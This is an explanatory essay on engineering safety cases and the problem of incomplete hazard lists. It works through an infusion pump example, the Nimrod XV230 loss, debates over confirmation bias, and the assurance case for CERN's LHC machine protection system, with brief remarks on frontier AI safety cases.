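# Safety cases for systems whose hazards cannot be listed in advance

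## How a safety case works and why it depends on a list of hazards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor decides whether to accept it. Railways, nuclear plants, oil platforms, military aircraft and some medical devices have safety cases. The wider term "assurance case" also covers arguments of the same form about other properties, such as security. Since 2024 the idea has also reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

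In most safety cases, engineers list what could go wrong, show that they have dealt with each item, and conclude that the system is safe enough. For a pump or a railway signal, they can draw up the list from decades of experience. It is much less clear what they should do with a system that changes every few weeks, or one whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion of 1974 and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The public inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and regulations followed in 1992. At about the same time, researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring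 Notation (GSN), a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. They based it partly on the model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in the 1950s. By 2014, about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

### Hazards, risk and the hazard log

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that the harm occurs with how severe it would be. A hospital infusion pump, for example, pushes fluid or a drug into a patient at a set rate. Air in the tubing is a hazard. A bubble entering the vein is a hazardous event, and the risk depends on how often that would happen and how badly it would hurt the patient. Engineers commonly place each hazard in a grid of likelihood against severity and use its position to decide how much more work it needs.

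The hazard log records the known hazards, their assessed risk, the measures against them and their status. Engineers keep it up to date for as long as the system is in use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for autonomous systems for the UK's defence research laboratory, expect a log to cover accidents, hazards, causes, risks and possible mitigations. A log can have gaps in any of these categories.

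### How engineers find hazards

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, began at the chemical company ICI in 1963, when three people met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a phenol plant. A HAZOP team divides the design into sections and states what each section should do. It then applies a fixed series of guide words (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than) to each important quantity in the section. For the flow in a pump's tubing, "no flow" suggests a kinked tube and "more flow" an overdose. "Reverse flow" is less obvious, but a pump standing well below the patient can siphon fluid backwards. "As well as" suggests air travelling along with the drug, and "other than" suggests the wrong drug. The guide words help the team imagine what could go wrong, but they require a settled design and a statement of intent, because the team identifies deviations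 by comparison with what was intended.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail, such as a valve sticking open, sticking shut or leaking, and traces each failure to its effect on the patient. This requires a parts list and some knowledge of how each part breaks. An FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so it tends to miss accidents in which two things fail together or everything works as designed.

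A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst names one unwanted event at the top and works out what would have to happen to produce it, joining the causes with AND and OR. An overdose might occur only if the motor runs fast AND the rate monitor misses it. Suppose the motor runs fast once in 1,000 years of use and the monitor is out of action one time in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, an overdose happens about once in ten million years of use. If the motor and monitor depend on the same power supply, the failures are not independent and the figure is invalid. Fault trees are good at finding the causes of a hazard, but someone has to identify the hazard first.

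System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts. The analyst first states the losses to prevent, then diagrams which people or components command which others and what feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long. For example, a nurse who starts an infusion pump while air is still in the line gives an unsafe command to a pump that is working correctly. STPA therefore finds accidents that FMEA misses, but it still requires the analyst to know the controllers, the commands each can give and the information each acts on.

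Manufacturers can also identify hazards from experience with similar machines, though the maker of the first machine of its kind has no such records to search. In guidance from 2014, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, advises infusion pump makers to search complaints, recall databases and injury reports on similar pumps. According to a 2012 University of Pennsylvania lecture, there were 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls for infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009.

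### The infusion pump argument

The FDA recommends but does not require a safety case for infusion pumps, which have become a standard teaching example. The hazard log for the example used here lists four hazards: overdose, underdose, air in the line and electric shock.

The author begins with the top goal, that the pump is acceptably safe for routine use in hospital. Each term needs a precise meaning. "The pump" is the device in a particular design document, "routine use" is use according to the user's guide, and "acceptably safe" needs a criterion. The author then chooses how to support the goal, in this case by taking the hazards in the log one by one and writing a subgoal for each. For the subgoal about air, the evidence might be a test report on a detector that stops the pump when a bubble passes. For the subgoal about electric shock, it might be measurements of leakage current. Replacing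 one claim with several smaller ones is called claim decomposition, and it continues until every branch ends in evidence.

In GSN, each of these pieces has a shape and a name. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is an alternative notation with fewer elements.

| GSN element | What it is in the pump case | CAE counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "The pump is acceptably safe for routine use in hospital", and the four subgoals below it | Claim |
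| Strategy | Argue over each hazard in the log | Argument |
| Context | The design document, the user's guide, the hazard log | No separate core element; the author makes the claim itself more precise |
| Assumption | The log contains every credible hazard | A claim without support, or a "side claim" if the author argues for it |
| Solution | The bubble detector test report, the leakage current measurements | Evidence |

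The official definition of GSN is in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers. It defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and its introductory example is that engineers have identified all credible hazards. In CAE, that statement belongs in a side claim, which justifies the step from the subclaims to the claim above them. Bloomfield and colleagues write that they often leave side claims out of an outline for brevity, though a real case would have to state and justify them. In either notation, it is therefore easy to draw a neat diagram even though nobody has argued that the list of hazards is complete.

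### What happens when a fifth hazard arrives

Write C1 to C4 for the four subgoals, so that C1 means "the pump's makers have controlled the risk of overdose", and so on. Write S for the top goal. It is tempting to read the diagram as saying that C1 to C4 together give S. They do not. The subgoals establish that every hazard in the log is under control, whereas S requires that every hazard the pump actually has is under control. To get from the first statement to the second one needs a further premise K, that the pump has no hazard that matters outside the log:

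(C1 and C2 and C3 and C4) and K → S

K, the completeness claim, is a different sort of claim from the others. An engineer can test C3 by feeding air into the line of a pump on a bench, but no bench test bears directly on K, because K is about the hazards that nobody thought to test for.

(Even with K in place the arrow is a little generous. Four risks that are each tolerable may add up to a total that is not, and a measure against one hazard can feed another, as when a limiter stops the pump on a false suspicion of overdose and leaves the patient with too little. A careful author would add claims about both.)

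Suppose the manufacturer sends out a software update. Nurses used to type in every prescription at the bedside, but now the hospital pharmacy can also send prescriptions to the pump over the network. Occasionally a pump receives the prescription for the next bed, and the patient gets the wrong drug. The pump delivers it at the programmed rate, with no air in the line and no current leaking from the case. C1 to C4 are still true, and every test report is still valid. But K is false, and without K the argument does not support S.

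S might still be true, since the mix-up could be very rare or nurses might always catch it. But the hospital has lost its reason for believing S. The diagram doesn't show this loss, so an assessor who checks all four branches will find them in order. The UK Ministry of Defence guidance *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that omissions are harder to spot than faults in what the author has presented, and that a poorly applied diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour.

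Writing the log in terms so general that nothing can fall outside it does not remove the need for a completeness claim. The FDA comes close to such a log with four "system hazards" for all infusion pumps: delivery error, incorrect therapy, contamination and traumatic injury. These categories are useful, and they show that the four-hazard log above was too short even before the update, since it had no entry for infection or the wrong drug. But an author who lists "delivery error" must still show control over all its causes, which means claiming that every cause has been found. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask for separate claims that the analysis has found all relevant scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls.

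A recall from November 2025 illustrates the lower level. Hospitals use ICU Medical's LifeShield software to manage drug libraries, the files of drugs and dose limits that their pumps use. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall LifeShield Infusion Safety Software Suite* (2025) concerns version 2.2.1. For some customers who had upgraded from an earlier version, the function that summarises library changes for review stopped working properly on the libraries they had carried over, according to RegDataLab's copy of the recall record (2025). Staff who did not check the changes another way risked over-delivery, under-delivery or a delay in setting up the pump. The fault affected only customers who had approved or locked certain pump libraries before upgrading, according to RecallCheck, and the recall covered only seven customers. Over-delivery is in every pump's hazard log, but the new version introduced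 this way of causing it.

### What can be said for completeness

Because so much of the safety case depends on K, K should have its own supporting argument. The FDA asks manufacturers for a separate argument, which it calls a confidence case, that their hazard analysis is complete. Hawkins develops one for an insulin pump whose hazard log contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Five claims support the completeness of that log: the process for identifying hazards is rigorous, the company has defined it clearly, staff followed it correctly, the people involved had enough experience, and reviewers checked the log thoroughly.

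All five are claims about people and procedures. They may well make completeness more likely, but all five can be true even when a diligent and experienced team following a good procedure has missed something. The Ministry of Defence guidance ranks kinds of argument by merit, with proofs and repeatable measurements at the top, then statistics, then independent review, and finally indirect arguments from staff competence and from having followed a process. Every branch of the case depends on the list of hazards being complete, yet that premise usually rests on the lowest-ranked kind of argument. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is generally hard to demonstrate for a qualitative analysis, and say that the author should show that the team used all reasonable means.

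Hawkins challenges the hazard list while building the safety case. For the insulin pump, he adds the objection "the hazard log may be incomplete" to the diagram (a doubt recorded this way is called a defeater) and looks for evidence to support it. Experience with earlier pumps shows that patients can have allergic reactions to the materials, so the team adds this hazard to the log and a fourth subgoal to the argument. Hawkins also asks for a system through which hospitals can report hazards that appear only in use. Some industries go further and attach numerical thresholds, or safety performance indicators, to individual claims. This is better than assuming without evidence that the log is complete, but some hazards will still come to light only once patients are using the pump, and the method does not establish how many.

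### As low as reasonably practicable

A safety case also needs a criterion for "acceptably safe". In British practice, the usual criterion is that the responsible organisation has reduced each risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, so an organisation may decline a further safety measure only when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose that fitting a second bubble detector to a hospital's pumps would cost £200,000 and avert harm worth £150,000. The detector would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the hospital should probably fit it, because a cost one third above the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The hospital could refuse if the detector cost £5 million. No single ratio defines gross disproportion, so the decision always involves judgement, and an ALARP argument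 has to set out the measures the engineers considered as well as those they adopted.

Whatever risk remains afterwards is residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues give this job to the "risk owner" or duty holder, who can accept the risk or spend more on reducing it. Regulators and users also have a say in how much risk is tolerable. Naming an owner is meant to make clear who made the decision and to leave a record that others can question later.

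Duty holders apply ALARP to one hazard at a time, so it covers only the hazards in the log. If a hazard is missing from the log, the duty holder cannot compare measures against it or weigh their costs, and has never decided to accept the risk, but the patient is still exposed to it.

### Four ways a list can fail

People often attribute accidents to "unknown" hazards, a term that covers at least four situations requiring different remedies.

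Sometimes the hazard was foreseeable, but the engineers missed it or misjudged it. They missed the allergic reaction in Hawkins's example, though it had already occurred with other pumps. Misjudgement is harder to see from outside, because the hazard is in the log but its likelihood or severity is wrong. In both cases the methods were adequate and the people using them fell short, so the right response is better analysis, wider reading and tougher reviewers.

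In other accidents, familiar parts combine in a way that nobody foresaw. In March 2026, AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026) reported a recall in the FDA's most serious class, for a hospital pump with two software faults. One was an inaccurate battery display after the pump had run for a long time on battery power. The FDA's guidance had listed battery failure among the most frequently reported pump problems since 2014, so a hazard list could have included it. The FDA explained that the other fault occurred when a nurse typed a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, and the rate exceeded the limits in the drug library. Pressing "Back" or "OK" then froze the pump's interface, and reprogramming could interrupt a running infusion. Number entry, dose limits and a "Back" button are all ordinary features. We can't tell from the recall whether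 the manufacturer's hazard log included this fault, and a strict judge might call it foreseeable too. Still, an analyst would have had to think of that particular combination, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of parts. STPA and large-scale simulation help here because they can find hazards that don't involve a broken part.

A third possibility is that the list was good when it was written, but the system or its use later changed. LifeShield is an example, as is the pump that takes prescriptions from the network. The remedy is to reopen the case whenever the system or its use changes, and Hawkins makes change a trigger for review. This is hard in practice because a review that takes months cannot keep up with software that changes weekly, and because the change may come in a neighbouring system that the pump's engineers do not control.

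In the last situation, nothing has changed and no part has failed, but the system does something that nobody specified or tested. There are few examples among infusion pumps, because people wrote down what a pump should do and programmed it line by line. The double-zero freeze surprised everyone, but an engineer with the source code could have worked it out beforehand and could certainly explain it afterwards. By contrast, Bloomfield and colleagues observe that when a system has learned its behaviour from data, engineers can trace a requirement to training data or test cases, but typically not to the particular elements that carry it out. They can show that the system handles individual examples correctly, but not that it meets the requirement in general.

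That removes much of what the hazard methods start from. A HAZOP team has no statement of intent for a behaviour that nobody intended, and an FMEA has no component whose failure would produce it. An analyst can start a fault tree only after someone has named the behaviour. STPA is less affected, since an analyst can list the commands a learned system can give without knowing why it would give them. That list is short for a machine with a few commands, such as brake, steer and accelerate, but not for a general-purpose AI model that writes text and runs programs. Feakins and colleagues, who want AI developers to adopt the established methods, acknowledge that it is currently unclear which hazardous events anyone should identify for a frontier system.

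## The Nimrod XV230 accident and a hazard that was listed but misjudged

Nimrod XV230 was a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case was less than two years old. The hazard log behind the safety case included this kind of fire, but engineers had rated the hazard wrongly.

A military Board of Inquiry worked out the probable physical cause. The defence secretary then asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to look into the wider reasons for the loss, and after a two-year inquiry the government published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

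### The fire

The Nimrod was a military descendant of the De Havilland Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. Haddon-Cave (2013) described its last flight in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from the elevator bay. The aircraft lost pressure within a minute, and the camera operator soon reported flames behind the engines on the starboard side. The pilots turned for Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, six minutes after the first fire warning. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

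The fire started in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment near the root of the wing. The cross-feed duct ran through the bottom of this bay and carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them, as JPT's *Risk management* explains. The duct could reach 400 degrees, and fuel pipes were close by. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during the refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source. The fuel probably reached the hot metal through a gap between two types of insulation, according to a Ministry of Defence statement carried by WiredGov (2007).

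The danger had built up over twenty years. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces it to three pieces of design work: the original duct around 1969, an extra air-conditioning pack connected to it around 1979, and permanent mid-air refuelling equipment around 1989. According to FlightGlobal, the RAF also confirmed that flight testing had already revealed the risk of fuel venting onto the pipe.

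### How the safety case was made

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in 2001. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, which produced the hazard analysis. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence research company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

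When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary. Some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately kept the amount of unfinished work from its customer and gave the impression that the task was complete. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

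The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and entered H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, Air Commodore George Baber, who led the team, told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The date of the grading isn't entirely clear. In a BBC report copied into a pilots' forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber dates it to a meeting in August 2004, but Haddon-Cave wrote that H73 was still unclassified at the handover.

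Either way, the wrong assumption was about likelihood. A fire in that bay could obviously destroy the aircraft, so the rating depended on how often fuel was likely to reach the duct. To estimate that, the team needed to know how often Nimrods leaked fuel and how often the ducts failed. In chapter 13 of the review, Haddon-Cave criticises the fleet's managers for not monitoring trends in leaks or analysing past duct failures. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard it as normal. The safety case was still unfinished when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

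According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, QinetiQ signed off BAE's work during a PowerPoint session without having read any of BAE's reports. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had taken no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. In the same speech, Haddon-Cave describes the case as entirely outsourced to the manufacturer. This simplifies his own findings, since the ministry's team did the last phase and gave H73 the rating that proved fatal.

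### Why the argument looked sound

In the infusion pump example, every subgoal remained true but the completeness claim K was false. In the Nimrod case, the log did contain the fire, but the subgoal that the risk from H73 was tolerable was false. The conclusion still follows from the premises, and the diagram looks the same as it would if they were all true. A reader who checks the subgoal finds that it rests on a hazard log entry marked "Tolerable".

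The ministry's current guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, advises teams to use the log as the primary source of the safety case's arguments. This keeps the two consistent, but it also carries any wrong rating in the log into the argument. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, warned in 2008 that an author can draw a box claiming that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to the log, where the reasoning may be much less straightforward. Haddon-Cave later repeated this warning. The open and unclassified hazards ought to have been easier to catch than a wrong rating, since anyone who read BAE's reports could have counted them.

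The completeness claim may not have been true either. Haddon-Cave wrote that a competent analysis would have identified the fire risk from the refuelling equipment as well as from the duct. This suggests the log listed the fire but not its most likely cause.

These failures rested on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people preparing the safety case thought they already knew the answer, so the work became a paperwork exercise. Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but for a rare hazard it is weaker than it sounds. If a hazard destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 30 years on average, and the losses occur at random, the chance of going 30 years without a loss is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The aircraft had also changed during those years. By 2004 the permanent refuelling equipment had been in use for only about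 15 years, and at that rate the chance of going 15 years without a loss is about 61%. Heavy use over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq came later still in the fleet's life, when the aircraft were older and harder to maintain.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults of military safety cases in general. For example, they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. He also complained that authors set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, which made the case a self-fulfilling prophecy.

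Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, objects to safety cases on similar grounds in papers that include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). Hawkins regards her as probably their most prominent critic. She argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. An engineer whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will notice its long service record and has little reason to search old leak reports. Regulators may be affected too. In a 2014 mailing list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that regulators who read a safety case adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it, when they should act as adversaries.

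Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, replied in the same thread. He asked why, if the bias was such a big problem, the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation did not suffer badly from it. According to a message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and assessors show no systematic bias under either. These are one person's impressions of colleagues. Even if accurate, they would show only that safety cases are no worse than the alternative, because assessors who were equally biased under both systems would look consistent too. In another message in that thread, the writer concedes that Leveson might be right that people wrongly conclude "acceptably safe" more often with safety cases than when regulators check off specific measures. He or she mainly objects to Leveson's use of a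 psychological term with a narrower meaning.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have all worked at York, where GSN was devised, gave a more considered reply in 2020. They reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development. But they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible and deserves attention. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and cites research for the claim that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

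The Nimrod accident partly supports Leveson. The aircraft's safety case was written long after development, so the premise that Habli and colleagues call false in general was true here. A team asked to show that the aircraft was unsafe would also have had good evidence to start from in the fuel pipes, which ran beside a very hot duct in a bay with no fire suppression. But bias does not explain the whole failure, because BAE left work undone and concealed it, and the people who should have checked did not read the reports. Any other method of certification would have been vulnerable to the same conduct.

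Other activities probably have this weakness too. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people unwarranted reassurance. They find it in the history of accidents and in everyday safety practice. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* aptly cites the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them in a different form.

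One remedy for the bias is to make authors record reasons their claims might be false, as the CERN accelerator's engineers did with defeaters. Haddon-Cave's remedy was to change the document's purpose.

### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", a name meant to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP." The proposal followed advice from Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, that authors should argue "the risks are controlled" and not "the system is safe". The regulator and the armed services would write the risk cases, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Each aircraft type would have a single short risk case, supported by one risk register.

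Haddon-Cave said in 2013 that the government had accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. But the ministry considered and rejected the idea of risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* keeps the old name and definition. Some of the substance carried over. The authority was created as a result of the review, and its manual makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing risks and has a chapter on the Nimrod's mistakes. Yet the authority also acknowledges in the manual that safety cases have too often become stores of evidence with no argument to connect it, which is much the same complaint Haddon-Cave made.

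The idea has come up again in healthcare and AI. Sujan et al. (2016) suggest that hospitals would do better to use safety cases to set out risks than to prove to a regulator that they are acceptably safe. Clymer and colleagues briefly proposed that reviewers of frontier AI read a risk case alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the field, cited the proposal. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

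A risk case might have made the Nimrod team more suspicious, and crews from Kinloss could have told them about leaks. The new name alone would have achieved little, because a team can label H73 "Tolerable" in a risk register as easily as in a hazard log. "Reasonable confirmation" is also a poor choice of phrase for a definition meant to discourage confirmation bias. The definition drops the word "argument" too, although an explicit argument at least gives a sceptical reader specific claims to challenge.

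The Nimrod had been in service for about 35 years when BAE handed over its analysis. Engineers understood what happens when fuel meets hot metal, and the log listed the hazard as H73. Wrong and incomplete hazard lists are therefore an old problem that can affect conventional machines too. But ordinary methods could have assessed H73 correctly, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of XV230.

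## The CERN accelerator's protection system and the tracking of doubts

Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by listing the reasons it could be false and removing them one by one. A team using it on the Nimrod would have had to write down what could make the "Tolerable" rating wrong, such as frequent fuel leaks, and then look for evidence that leaks were rare. Francis Bacon proposed this way of testing theories in 1620. *Eliminative Induction* (2013), a short paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, adapted it to assurance cases. It followed their longer report, *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012).

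Safety engineers later applied the method to the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN. Unusually, they published the whole argument, and CERN's experts checked it.

### Three ways to attack an argument

A defeater can attack a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference that connects them. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the claim is wrong (a rebutting defeater). If Tweety is a bat, the evidence is wrong (an undermining defeater). If Tweety is a chick of a species that can fly, the evidence is right but the conclusion is still in doubt (an undercutting defeater).

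In their longer example, the claim is that the designers of a medical device have dealt with entry errors caused by its keypad. Three rebutting defeaters describe design errors: a finger hits two keys at once, users read the markings differently, and one push registers twice. The inference is that if the designers have dealt with every identified design error, they have dealt with the entry errors. The undercutting defeater is that they have not identified every design error.

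That last doubt is the infusion pump's completeness claim K in negated form. Slides from a later talk, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015), give the presence of a hazard as an example of a rebutting defeater. A hazard log is therefore a list of rebutting defeaters, and the possibility that the log is incomplete is an undercutting defeater. Eliminative argumentation requires the author to state the inference and look for conditions under which it would fail, so K at least gets its own box in the argument diagram.

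Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as a count. For the claim that the keypad's markings are unambiguous, they end up with six specific doubts and remove four, which gives a confidence of 4|6, read as "four out of six". The two remaining doubts are whether the people in the trials were typical users and whether they used the keypad under typical conditions. The count is not a probability, and even full confidence, such as 6|6, means only that the engineers have removed every doubt they thought of. A careless team that thinks of three doubts and removes them all, scoring 3|3, looks better than a careful team that removes nine out of ten, scoring 9|10. Goodenough and colleagues are therefore more interested in the remaining doubts than in the total. They acknowledge that anyone can always think of another doubt, which many newcomers find disturbing, and say that in practice engineers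 stop when no further doubt seems credible.

### What the protection system does

The LHC sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel at nearly the speed of light, and more than 10,000 magnets bend and focus them. Viger, Joyce and colleagues write in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* that a single beam has the energy of an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. A beam that strays from its path can seriously damage the accelerator. The argument for the protection system is strictly an assurance case rather than a safety case, since it concerns damage to the machine and not harm to people. It covers beam losses but not the other main danger, a superconducting magnet suddenly ceasing to superconduct.

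The Machine Protection System has four main parts. About 4,000 beam loss monitors detect particles that leave the beam. The beam interlock has about 200 connections to the monitors and other equipment, and transmits a continuous "beam permit" only while all of them report safe conditions. When the permit stops, the beam dumping system powers magnets that divert the beams into a large graphite block. The fourth part calculates values such as the beam energy, which the monitors use to set their alarm thresholds.

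All this has to happen within 400 microseconds of a failure. The monitors have 80 microseconds to detect and report a loss, the interlock takes up to 120 to process the signal and pass it on, and the dump takes up to 178. The worst case is therefore 378 microseconds, which leaves a margin of 22.

The dump is the slowest step because it has to wait for a three-microsecond gap in the beam that contains no particles. The magnets should switch on during this gap, since a half-powered magnet sends particles the wrong way. The gap can take 89 microseconds to come round, and the beam then needs another 89 to leave the ring. If the system loses track of the gap, it dumps the beam anyway, and absorbers protect the machine from the stray particles. Engineers call this an asynchronous dump and try to avoid it.

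### From a claim to its evidence

Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy, and a doctoral student from the University of Toronto wrote the safety case from public documents. The consultancy had audited parts of the system for CERN between 2009 and 2012, so the team already knew something about it. The case has 506 nodes (boxes in the diagram), including 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 70 pieces of evidence. Writing it took 91.9 working days, a very small effort compared with the roughly $200 million that Viger and colleagues estimate CERN spent on building the protection system.

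The safety case divides its top claim, that the system protects against damage from potential beam losses, into one claim for each of the system's four parts. In the interlock's branch, claim C0030 is that the interlock will transmit the loss of the beam permit to the dumping system in less than 100 microseconds. The safety case lists four ways this could fail. One, defeater D0031, is that damage to the loop carrying the permit interferes with the transmission.

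The interlock loop carries a 10 MHz signal for as long as the beam has permission to run. If something damages the loop, the signal disappears and the dumping system dumps the beam (evidence node E0534). The damage described in D0031 therefore triggers the safe response, whereas damage to an ordinary alarm wire could stop the alarm from getting through. But the step from C0030 to the four failures also depends on there being no fifth failure, which is a smaller version of the completeness claim made for the pump.

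The defeaters were especially useful for finding dependencies between parts of the system, which no single branch would have shown. Each of the four authors wrote the branch for one part. Claim C0103, in the dumping system's branch, is that the absorbers will safely absorb beam losses. Their heat capacity is sufficient for a normal beam but might not be if the particles are packed more densely than usual, which the dumping system cannot control. The authors recorded this doubt as D0232 and eventually answered it from another branch, which explains how the loss monitors check that the density stays normal. They found six such links between branches, all underneath defeaters.

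### What the experts confirmed

Before CERN saw the case, the 105 doubts were sorted by how well the public documents dealt with them. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the list, and 27 doubts changed category.

| How well the documents dealt with the doubt | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood | 13 | 23 |
| Understood | 50 | 57 |
| Some understanding | 24 | 14 |
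| Not explored | 6 | 3 |
| Residual risk | 9 | 7 |
| Not relevant | 3 | 1 |

All 27 moved into the two best-understood categories, because the experts could explain protective measures that the authors had missed or only partly understood. Ten doubts remained that the documents did not detail: the seven residual risks and the three that nobody had explored. The experts agreed that all ten were relevant. This is the study's best evidence that the method is useful, though it found gaps in public documents, and CERN's engineers may already have known about all ten doubts.

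Viger and colleagues also calculate precision and recall. Precision is the share of the doubts they called relevant that were relevant. The experts confirmed all 102, so precision is 102/102 = 1. Recall is the share of all relevant doubts that they had identified as relevant. The review produced six that they had missed: two they had listed but dismissed as irrelevant, three they had written as claims, and one new doubt. Recall is therefore 102/(102 + 6) = 0.94.

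The 94% is a share of the 108 doubts that the authors or CERN's experts knew about, so it doesn't measure how much of what could go wrong with the protection system the case covers. If there are *u* further problems that neither group knows about, the true share is 102/(108 + *u*), which is 0.85 if *u* is 12 and 0.49 if *u* is 100. The published figure would be 0.94 in both cases, and the study contains no information about *u*.

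The figure is probably too high even as a comparison with expert knowledge. The experts corrected an existing list, and might have thought of more doubts if they had written their own. The LHC is also a mature, well-documented machine, and Viger and colleagues expect lower scores for less mature systems. For the first system of its kind, the experts would also know less, so agreement with them would be weaker evidence.

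### What an open doubt does to the argument

The infusion pump's diagram did not change when someone found a hazard missing from the log. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules under which such a discovery would change the diagram. Assurance 2.0 is a strict method for writing assurance cases, with supporting software. It gives every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported.

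| Part of the case | Its value |
|---|---|
| An assumption that the author has justified | True |
| A claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| A claim that rests on subclaims and perhaps a side claim | True if all of those are true, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim under an ordinary defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim under an "exact" defeater, which states its direct negation | The opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

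An ordinary defeater therefore weakens the argument before anyone has investigated it. If a subclaim is false, the claim above it becomes unsupported, not false.

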